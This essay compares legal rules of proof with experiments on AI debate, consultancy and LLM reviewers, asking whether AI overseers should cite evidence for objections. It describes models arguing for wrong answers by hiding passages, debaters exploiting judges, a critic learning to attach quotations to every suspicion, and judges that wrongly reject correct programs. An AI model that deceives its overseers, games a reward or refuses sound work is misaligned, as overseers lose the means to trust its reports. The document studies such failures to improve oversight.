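A draft rule on deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI, assigns the two burdens to different sides. Judge Jesse Furman sets out the working text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He chairs the committee, a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording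 would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The accusation alone would not trigger an inquiry, because otherwise parties would have to defend every video they offered.

A citation rule could divide the work in the same way. Once the overseer quoted the price range in passage 1, the assistant would have to defend its reply, perhaps by arguing that nobody can calculate a total without the floor area. The overseer would need only enough evidence to justify asking for a response, and the final decision could wait until both sides had spoken. This suits cases where the assistant has information that the overseer lacks. But the assistant would also have to spend some effort answering baseless objections, so the threshold for raising one can't be trivial.

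The first threshold can still be too high for someone without access to the right records. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes eight facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, suggested a challenger might use, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the history of who held the file. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and surrounding circumstances, and the party offering the recording may control much of that information.

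For now, the committee sees no need to adopt the rule, partly because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, 15 of 931 responding judges reported a challenge to a recording or photograph as a deepfake. But the survey counted only fakes that somebody had noticed and challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which fabricated audiovisual material from an informant led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the committee heard of it only because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but the case still shows that a low count of objections is weak evidence that few fabrications go undetected.

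### Two witnesses or a confession

A well-documented failure of a strict evidence rule comes from continental Europe. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part in trials by ordeal, in which courts had looked to God for a verdict, so human judges now had to decide. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), the legal historian John Langbein argues that people would accept such judges only if the law left them little discretion. Lawyers in Italy and in the Church therefore developed what historians call Roman-canon proof, under which a court could convict someone of a serious crime only on the testimony of two eyewitnesses or a confession.

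Circumstantial evidence, however strong, could not replace eyewitnesses or a confession. Langbein gives the example of a suspect seen running from a murdered man's house and later found with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods. Since nobody had seen the stabbing, the court couldn't convict without a confession.

Requiring two eyewitnesses or a confession protected people from conviction on rumour or a judge's suspicion. But many serious crimes happen without two eyewitnesses, so authorities needed confessions, which they could obtain by force. The law allowed torture once there was "half proof", such as one eyewitness or sufficiently strong circumstantial evidence. On Langbein's account, the law of proof therefore led to torture. A judge could not convict on circumstantial evidence such as a dagger and stolen goods, but he could use it to order torture and then convict on the confession.

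Lawyers knew that people in pain say what their interrogators want to hear, so they tried to make confessions more reliable. Interrogators were supposed to avoid leading questions, get details that only the culprit would know, and check those details. The accused also had to repeat the confession later, away from the torture chamber. In practice, interrogators often neglected the checks, and they could resume the torture if the accused took the confession back.

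In England, by comparison, juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, so prosecutors needed confessions much less. Langbein found only 81 cases between 1540 and 1640 in which the English authorities had ordered torture, many of them involving threats to the state. The comparison can't isolate the effect of one rule, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

Langbein also argues that abolishing judicial torture became practical because courts had gradually gained the power to impose lesser punishments, such as forced labour, on evidence short of full proof. They could then punish the man with the dagger without forcing him to confess. Langbein disputes the familiar story that Enlightenment writers ended torture by exposing its cruelty, since its defects had been common knowledge for centuries. Other historians give less weight to the formal rule. In *Evaluation of Evidence*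 (2019), Mirjan Damaška argues that judges under Roman-canon law had more freedom to weigh evidence than the standard account allows.

From the late eighteenth century, continental legal systems moved to free evaluation of evidence, in which no rule sets how many witnesses are needed to prove a fact. French jurors had to ask themselves whether they were inwardly convinced. German judges may also weigh evidence freely, but they must explain in writing which facts they found and why they convicted. This differs from a citation rule because judges may use any lawful evidence, and from free-form judgment because they must account for how they used it.

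An AI overseer may start to manufacture whatever evidence the rule accepts. If a critic is rewarded in training only for objections with quotations, it may learn to attach a quotation to every suspicion, whether or not the quotation supports it. Shao and colleagues had to close a similar loophole in their proof verifier. A rule that quotations must be checked for support reduces the incentive to manufacture evidence, as the old safeguards on confessions were meant to do, but only if somebody carries out the checks.

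### Crimes without a second witness

Scotland still generally requires corroboration in criminal cases. Evidence from a second source must support both that the crime happened and that the accused committed it, so a court can't convict on one witness's testimony alone. The rule guards against a single mistaken or lying witness, but it also makes sexual offences and domestic abuse hard to prosecute, because they usually happen in private.

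Scottish courts eased this problem in 1930 in *Moorov v HM Advocate*. Several women accused their employer, a Glasgow shopkeeper, of indecent assault, but most of the assaults had only one witness. The court held that the women's accounts could corroborate one another if the offences were similar enough and close enough in time to form a single course of conduct. This helps when several victims of the same offender come forward, but a person attacked once by someone nobody else accuses still needs another source of evidence.

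In 2011 a review by the senior judge Lord Carloway recommended abolishing Scotland's corroboration requirement. The Scottish government proposed to do so, then dropped the plan in 2015 after strong opposition from lawyers and judges. Opponents had particular reason to fear wrongful convictions, because a Scottish jury could then convict by eight votes to seven. A corroboration rule may be more valuable where other safeguards are weak, so it is risky to judge the rule on its own.

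The courts then changed what counted as corroboration. In 1997, *Smith v Lees* had held that the distress of a complainer (the person who reports the offence) soon after an alleged attack could not corroborate her account of what physically happened. In October 2023, seven judges overruled that decision. They held that distress could corroborate an account of rape, and that prosecutors did not need to corroborate penetration and lack of consent separately. A year later, nine judges held that what a complainer told someone else shortly after the event could also help corroborate her account, including her identification of the attacker.

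These decisions let courts use more evidence without requiring a second eyewitness. A friend who saw the complainer crying can describe her distress first-hand. But the distress, the early statement and her testimony all ultimately come from the complainer, so they are less independent than the accounts of two bystanders would be. The early statement has some value because she made it before a trial was in prospect, but she could still have lied or been mistaken from the start.

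The same choice arises when an AI agent harms someone in an unlogged conversation. If only logs can be cited, the user's complaint can't support an objection. Allowing complaints made at the time would cover more harms, but the reviewer would have to judge the user's credibility. Legal systems have mostly accepted the need to make such judgments. In England, for example, a court can usually convict on the evidence of one credible witness, and in 1994 Parliament abolished the mandatory warning to juries about relying on a sexual complainant's uncorroborated word. The two-witness rule survives mainly for a few offences, such as treason, for which the US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court.

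### Reasons tied to a record

Like AI overseers, and unlike trial juries, government agencies must give reasons that someone else will review. A US agency that sets a safety standard or denies a licence must explain its decision using the material it had at the time. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and decisions from formal hearings that lack substantial evidence.

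The requirement compensates for the courts' limited expertise. A judge may not know how safe a car should be but can check whether the agency considered the relevant data and whether its conclusion follows. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. Government lawyers can't defend a poorly explained decision by offering a better reason in court. The court usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result with a proper explanation. The SEC did so after *Chenery*, and the Court upheld its second decision in 1947.

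*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) shows how this review works. The road-safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the requirement. It explained that manufacturers planned to fit mostly automatic belts that people could detach, so the benefits were doubtful. The Court found this explanation inadequate because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of simply requiring airbags. Checking citations alone would not have revealed this omission, since every fact the agency cited could have been correct.

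In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess whether evidence is substantial in light of the whole record, including whatever detracts from it. An overseer can accurately quote a damaging sentence but leave out the next one, which explains it. A checker that sees only the quotation will approve the objection, so a citation rule modelled on this case would also give the checker the surrounding material.

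The reason an official gives for a decision may not be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it needed a citizenship question on the census to enforce voting rights. Internal documents, some of them missing from the original record, indicated that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for this justification afterwards. The Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back. It objected because the public is entitled to know why officials act, even if a different official could have made the same decision for good reasons. A contrived explanation is the legal counterpart of an unfaithful citation, which is one that doesn't reflect the real reason for an objection.

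Agencies can sometimes act on weak evidence. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on media ownership after concluding that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data were poor, and it had received little when it asked for better evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the decision as reasonable, noting that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. That makes sense when a decision can't wait for perfect information, but a group whose losses nobody has measured will struggle to show that an agency's prediction is wrong.

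Demanding reasons can also change which problems an agency tackles. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court challenges helped push the road-safety agency away from setting standards for future cars and towards recalling defective ones. A defect in an existing car is easier to prove than the future benefits of a standard. They judged that recalls did much less for safety. Other pressures also contributed to the shift. An overseer that must cite evidence for every objection might likewise favour the problems that are easiest to document.

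### More proof for graver consequences

Modern courts vary the strength of proof with what will happen next. In the United States, the main steps are roughly these:

| Consequence | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| A brief police stop | Reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts |
| An arrest or search | Probable cause |
| An ordinary civil judgment | More likely than not |
| Involuntary commitment to a mental hospital | Clear and convincing evidence |
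| A criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Decision theory offers a simple justification. Acting on an accusation is worthwhile when the probability that it is true exceeds

C<sub>false alarm</sub> / (C<sub>false alarm</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. C. M. A. McCauliff, in *Burdens of Proof* (1982), reported that federal judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt close to this, at about 90% on average, and reasonable suspicion at about 30%.

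The threshold sets how probable an accusation has to be. Roman-canon law also fixed the kind of evidence that could make it that probable, and a citation rule likewise fixes the kind of evidence. In the filter example, 58% of cited objections were true, which would justify asking someone to investigate but is far below 91%. Requiring a citation is therefore a poor substitute for deciding how much certainty a particular action needs. An organisation could let an uncited objection prompt a closer look, but require strong, independently checked evidence before it shuts a system down or accuses a person of misconduct.

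Even the lowest standard in the table requires some specific grounds. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop and search people briefly without probable cause, but only if officers could point to "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch. This resembles a mild citation rule, and such a rule can weaken in practice, as it did in New York. Police there recorded 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012 on forms with checkboxes for the reason. According to Judge Shira Scheindlin's opinion in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), officers ticked "furtive movements" on 42% of the forms, and 88% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

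A vague reason that fits almost anyone does little to filter out bad stops. But the forms did let an expert analyse millions of stops and identify at least 200,000 that lacked reasonable suspicion by the officers' own account. That was a lower limit because the analysis mostly had to take the ticked boxes at face value.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

American rule-makers have been trying since 2023 to decide what courts should require of AI-generated evidence. Rule 702 already applies when a human expert relies on an AI system, but it leaves a gap when someone without expertise presents the output, such as a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The first version of proposed Rule 707, quoted by Law360, would have applied Rule 702's standards to this "machine-generated evidence", with an exception for basic scientific instruments.

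The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Furman reports that some commentators saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Williams in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026).

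In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft note recommends that courts usually exclude output that nobody can explain, but a party could overcome this with an expert who describes the system's training and shows that it rarely errs.

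This exception matters for AI overseers because it treats a measured track record as a possible substitute for an explanation. An overseer that had found 95% of planted faults with few false alarms, in work similar to that under review, might deserve attention even when it couldn't cite evidence. Under the note, courts should also consider whether the validation was done in similar circumstances and whether outsiders could evaluate the system. An error rate measured on school mathematics would be weak evidence of how well an overseer judges medical advice.

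No version of Rule 707 is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technical and legal experts in October about whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

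The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The existing hearsay exceptions would then help courts decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

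### Where the comparison with courts fails

In court, parties can demand documents, summon witnesses and question them under oath, and each side has a reason to find what the other has missed. An AI overseer often must decide from a fixed set of passages or logs. If it can't ask for more, a proof requirement borrowed from courts will exclude more true objections than it would in a courtroom. An overseer that can run tests, question the system under review or ask affected users what happened is closer to the position of a court.

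Errors also have different consequences in criminal court and in AI oversight. Criminal courts tolerate many wrongful acquittals because a conviction can take away someone's liberty. A false alarm about a draft answer may take a few minutes to check, while a missed error may reach thousands of users. In that case, applying the criminal standard of proof would be a mistake. The courts' caution becomes relevant again when an objection is about a person, such as when an AI reviewer accuses a student of cheating or recommends closing a customer's account.

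Human witnesses can also face prosecution for perjury, and experts have reputations to protect. A model that invents a fault faces no comparable consequence unless its developers build one into training or stop using it. But people can test a model in ways no court could test a witness. They can give it the same case a thousand times, change one sentence, or hide the evidence, and see whether its objection changes.

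Researchers can plant faults in the work an overseer reviews, so they know the right answers in advance. They can then give the overseer the same work with and without a citation rule, and count the faults it misses and the false objections it raises. Courts can't run this test because they can't retry the same defendants under a different rule of proof and compare the verdicts with the truth.

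## Experiments with debaters who quote a text the judge cannot read

The experiments closest to retrying a case under different rules of proof use science fiction stories. Two debaters who can read a story argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who can't read it decides between them. The judge can check only what the debaters quote.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Each debater criticizes the other's answer, so debate tests whether objections help a judge who knows less than the debaters.

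### A hidden story and a quotation checker

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of the same model each defended one answer for three rounds, writing up to 150 words per round without seeing the other's argument for that round.

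The debaters put their quotations inside tags. A program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told model judges to trust only verified quotations. This is a fairly mild citation rule, because the program doesn't check whether a quotation supports the debater's claim, and debaters could also argue without quoting anything.

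For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. It could write 300 words per round, to match the combined length of two debaters' arguments. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
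|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges who could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. The best debaters and judges in 2024 were versions of GPT-4. Later models have long since overtaken them, so the comparisons between formats now matter more than the percentages.

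In one comparison, the researchers made debaters and consultants more persuasive by having them write several drafts and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Rewarding an overseer for convincing people is therefore riskier when nobody argues against it.

Later researchers trained the debaters instead of only choosing among their drafts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, again with verified quotations, helped judges reach more accurate verdicts. But training can also teach debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as it did in an experiment on mathematics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester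 and colleagues, 2026).

### Quotations with and without arguments

Khan and colleagues also compared three versions of their experiment, in which the models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The arguments-only version resembles free-form judgment, and the quotations-only version resembles a very strict citation rule. In both debate and consultancy, model judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone.

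Khan and colleagues' explanation is that a model defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote. It can make up a version of the story in which its answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell. Arguments helped the wrong side even when they came with quotations, but the researchers kept both arguments and quotations in their main experiments because people find quotations easier to follow with some explanation.

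This is good evidence for a citation rule, but the conditions favoured one. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The story therefore nearly always contained evidence for the right answer, so coverage was close to 100%. They ran this comparison only with model judges. They also point out that a stronger model may know things it can't easily cite, which a quotations-only format would exclude.

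Arguments can also mislead when there is no source text. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model gave a true answer to a question, another defended a false one, and a model of the same kind judged between them after one round. The five models tested had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they could write arguments that persuaded the judge to choose the false answer, often with high confidence.

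Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite being instructed not to. Deleting these quotations before the judge sees them would be safer, but a program that requires exact matches would also delete an honest quotation with one wrong word.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

A verified quotation is genuine but may not mean what the debater claims. In one sample argument that Khan and colleagues published, a debater denies that the story's narrator sees a man called Gorb as a hero and quotes the narrator: "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." An opponent could quote only "I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" as a sign of admiration, and the program would verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify a question quoted as a statement.

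Even a quotation in its full context may be unrepresentative. Suppose a consultant defended the second-floor reply to a judge who couldn't see the three passages. The consultant could quote passages 2 and 3 accurately but omit the price range in passage 1. The judge could ask whether any passage gave a price, but would have to trust the answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested human debaters and consultants, mostly students from New York University's debate team. The judges could see only the parts of a story that these experts quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

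Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more evidence. Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. The number of citations an overseer gives is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust it.

Both groups of researchers examined why human judges had chosen wrong answers. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The table gives the share of these mistakes that involved each cause, and a single mistake could have several:

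| Cause of the mistake | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | – | 52% | – |
| Honest side chose or used evidence poorly | 13% | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked something important | 11% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
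| Answer was hard to show by quotation | 5% | 26% | – | – |
| Answer was only implicit in the text | 4% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

The main problem in consultancy was that dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges asked questions to draw out the missing passages, but often failed. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had no contrary evidence to show, or was dishonest and hiding it.

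An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage. If the opponent leaves a claim unchallenged, the claim is more believable even without a quotation, because someone who wants to win and can search the text would probably have quoted a refutation if one existed. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants.

But this only works if the opponent is competent. Khan and colleagues found that the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Often the story contained a passage that settled the question, but the honest debater failed to use it or repeated an old quotation. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of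 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than people did and repeated itself, but it was also worse at defending wrong answers.

Better debaters may help less when the answer is hard to show by quotation. This difficulty contributed to 26% of the mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates, or about 3% of all their debates. They had already removed questions that readers found ambiguous, so the share would probably be higher in ordinary oversight work, where nobody selects questions for having a clear answer in the record.

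An overseer that works alone under a citation rule is more like a consultant than a debater, because it quotes evidence for its objection and no one is assigned to look for evidence against it. An organisation could address this by letting the system under review reply, or by asking a second model to search the source for contrary evidence. The second option is safer if the system under review tends to agree with any criticism it receives.

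### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The judges in these experiments couldn't read the story, so some of the benefit of debate came from giving them parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by comparing debate with other formats on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and the debaters had the same information.

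Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the article was hidden, debate also beat an unaided judge, but it didn't beat a judge who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over an unaided judge. An overseer that can read the source should therefore usually do so, and quotations are most valuable when the source is too long or confidential to show the overseer.

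Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is an easy format to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. They therefore also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When one debater chose an answer and another had to oppose it, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. An opponent can therefore help judges even when the first debater hasn't been told to argue for the wrong answer.

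Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change people's minds about unfamiliar science, such as whether mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) raises safety concerns. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text and argued in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, debate similarly raised human accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy made no clear difference.

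These gains are real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The questions differed too much from Khan and colleagues' to compare the result directly with their 88%, but the gap is probably partly because the earlier judges saw verified quotations from a source that settled the question.

Models gained less from these debates than people did. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among model judges didn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold true beliefs and others false ones. After the debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its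 accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Agreement among overseers is therefore weak evidence when they are copies of one model and can rely only on each other's arguments.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Even when a judge can see everything, a good objection may help it find a fault it would have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

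The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and averaged the two scores. A judge that approves everything scores zero on one half of this measure, however many solutions are right.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 |
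|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed.

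The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the judge without a critic then did better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that the original prompt, which encouraged scepticism, made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones. This suggests that giving an overseer something specific to check helps more than telling it to be suspicious.

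The successful judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. They worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of a sample of their correct verdicts, depending on the pairing and format. The unsuccessful judges often just summarised what the critic had said, and they checked less with a critic than without one. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

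Checking may not fully explain the result. In the successful pairings, the critic was also clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two it was barely better. With only five pairings, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more diligent judge.

The critic's opening message provided all of the measurable benefit. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. In earlier experiments from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had found that judges who saw only the proposed answers were at least as accurate, in almost every condition, as judges who also saw the speeches. A long exchange of arguments thus seems to add little to a verdict, though it might still be useful in training.

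One programming problem shows how a single objection can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point is directly below the top one, because the top point's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have size 1. The proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. With a critic, the judge checked the formula and tried three points with a requested total of 3. The program failed to reject this request, although the smallest possible total for three points is 5. The judge then rejected the program.

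In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently dismissed a correct objection. The critic had pointed out that a program failed at 0, though it worked for every whole number from 1 upwards. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0, but the program had no such rule and would have printed 4. The critic's claim was specific enough for the judge to check, and running the program once on 0 would have settled the matter.

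## Experiments with reviewers who must point to evidence for each fault

In the debate experiments, the judge could see only the quoted parts of the story. Most AI overseers can read the source themselves, so a citation rule only requires them to show which part of it an objection is based on. Few experiments have measured the effect of this requirement, while many more have measured the effect of letting an overseer see the source. The gains from seeing the source are larger and could easily be credited to citation rules by mistake.

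### Tests of the citation requirement

In the most direct test, Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint. This cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by half a percentage point. They tested 166 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by people. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, already saw the question, the passages and a list of requirements that defined what counted as a fault. It reviewed each answer three times, and a complaint from any review counted.

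Only 33 of the 166 answers were free of errors, so the improvement amounts to about 95 false alarms instead of 111, in a single run with one judge. The researchers had set a threshold of a 25% cut before the run, but the cut was 14%.

The experiment also introduced numbered sentences and required citations at the same time. Numbering may help a judge find its way around the passages even if it never has to cite them, and a third condition with numbers but no citations would have separated the two effects. The experiment also didn't discard complaints with poor citations, so it tested only the weakest form of the rule.

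Another comparison suggests that requiring evidence can cause a much larger increase in missed faults. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompts for judges that check whether a long answer is faithful to a document, using about 400 answers that people had already labelled. Two of the prompts had the judge go through the answer sentence by sentence and quote an excerpt for each sentence it found supported or contradicted. When a sentence had no adequate support, one prompt let the judge object without quoting anything, while the other required it to quote the passage that came closest to supporting the sentence.

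| Judge | Sound answers flagged, no excerpt needed | Sound answers flagged, excerpt needed | Faulty answers missed, no excerpt needed | Faulty answers missed, excerpt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35% | 31% | 34% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 56% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 32% | 53% |

With the excerpt requirement, all three judges raised fewer false alarms but missed 13 to 21 percentage points more of the faulty answers. They may have missed more because they struggled to object to sentences that had no basis anywhere in the document, since such a sentence may have no near match to quote. But the comparison is confounded, because the prompt that required no excerpt also told the judge to be very strict and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence was indisputable. That instruction alone could have produced more correct objections and more false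 alarms.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a successor to that benchmark, compared the original prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of sound answers flagged rose from 7% to 27%. The comparison did not test the excerpt requirement separately, but it shows that small changes in wording can have large effects, so it is risky to attribute a 14% cut in false alarms to citations.

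Asking for reasons without asking for evidence can make matters worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written descriptions. The models answered either with a bare yes or no, or with a yes or no followed by a short explanation. These are the results on one set of programming tasks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation |
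|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% |

The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the request for an explanation seems to have been enough to change some models' verdicts. The three models that became stricter also accepted fewer faulty programs, but these improvements were smaller than the rise in wrong rejections. GPT-4o's rate of accepting faulty programs fell from 2% to zero, and Llama's from 17% to 7%.

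Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. Nearly half claimed in broad terms that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task never stated. A rule that demanded a failing input or the exact words of the violated requirement would have excluded many of these objections. Jin and Chen recommend such a rule but tested a different remedy. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on a set of tests. If both passed and behaved identically, they overturned the rejection because the fix was unnecessary.

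On the programming tasks in the table, this cut wrong rejections from 55% to 16% on average across the five models, and on two other sets of tasks it cut them by more than half. Acceptance of faulty programs rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any set of tasks. The result is impressive, but the tests included the benchmark's own, which are close to an answer key. A reviewer of new code would rarely have such complete tests.

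*FactReview* tested a program and a language model on the same fixed decision rules and the same evidence about claims in scientific papers. The language model had a higher false-support rate than the program (12.4% vs. 6.8%) and found fewer of the known issues (71.3% vs. 76.4%). When a condition for accepting an objection is simple enough to write as code, a program should therefore apply it, because a language model may not follow the rule even when given it.

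No published experiment appears to have given an overseer the same material twice and changed only whether its objections must cite evidence. The evidence for the rule's effect on reviewers therefore comes from one small run and one confounded comparison of prompts, which give different results for how many real faults go unreported because of the rule.

### The larger effect of seeing the source

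By comparison, the effect of seeing the source is well established. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim was supposed to follow from. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

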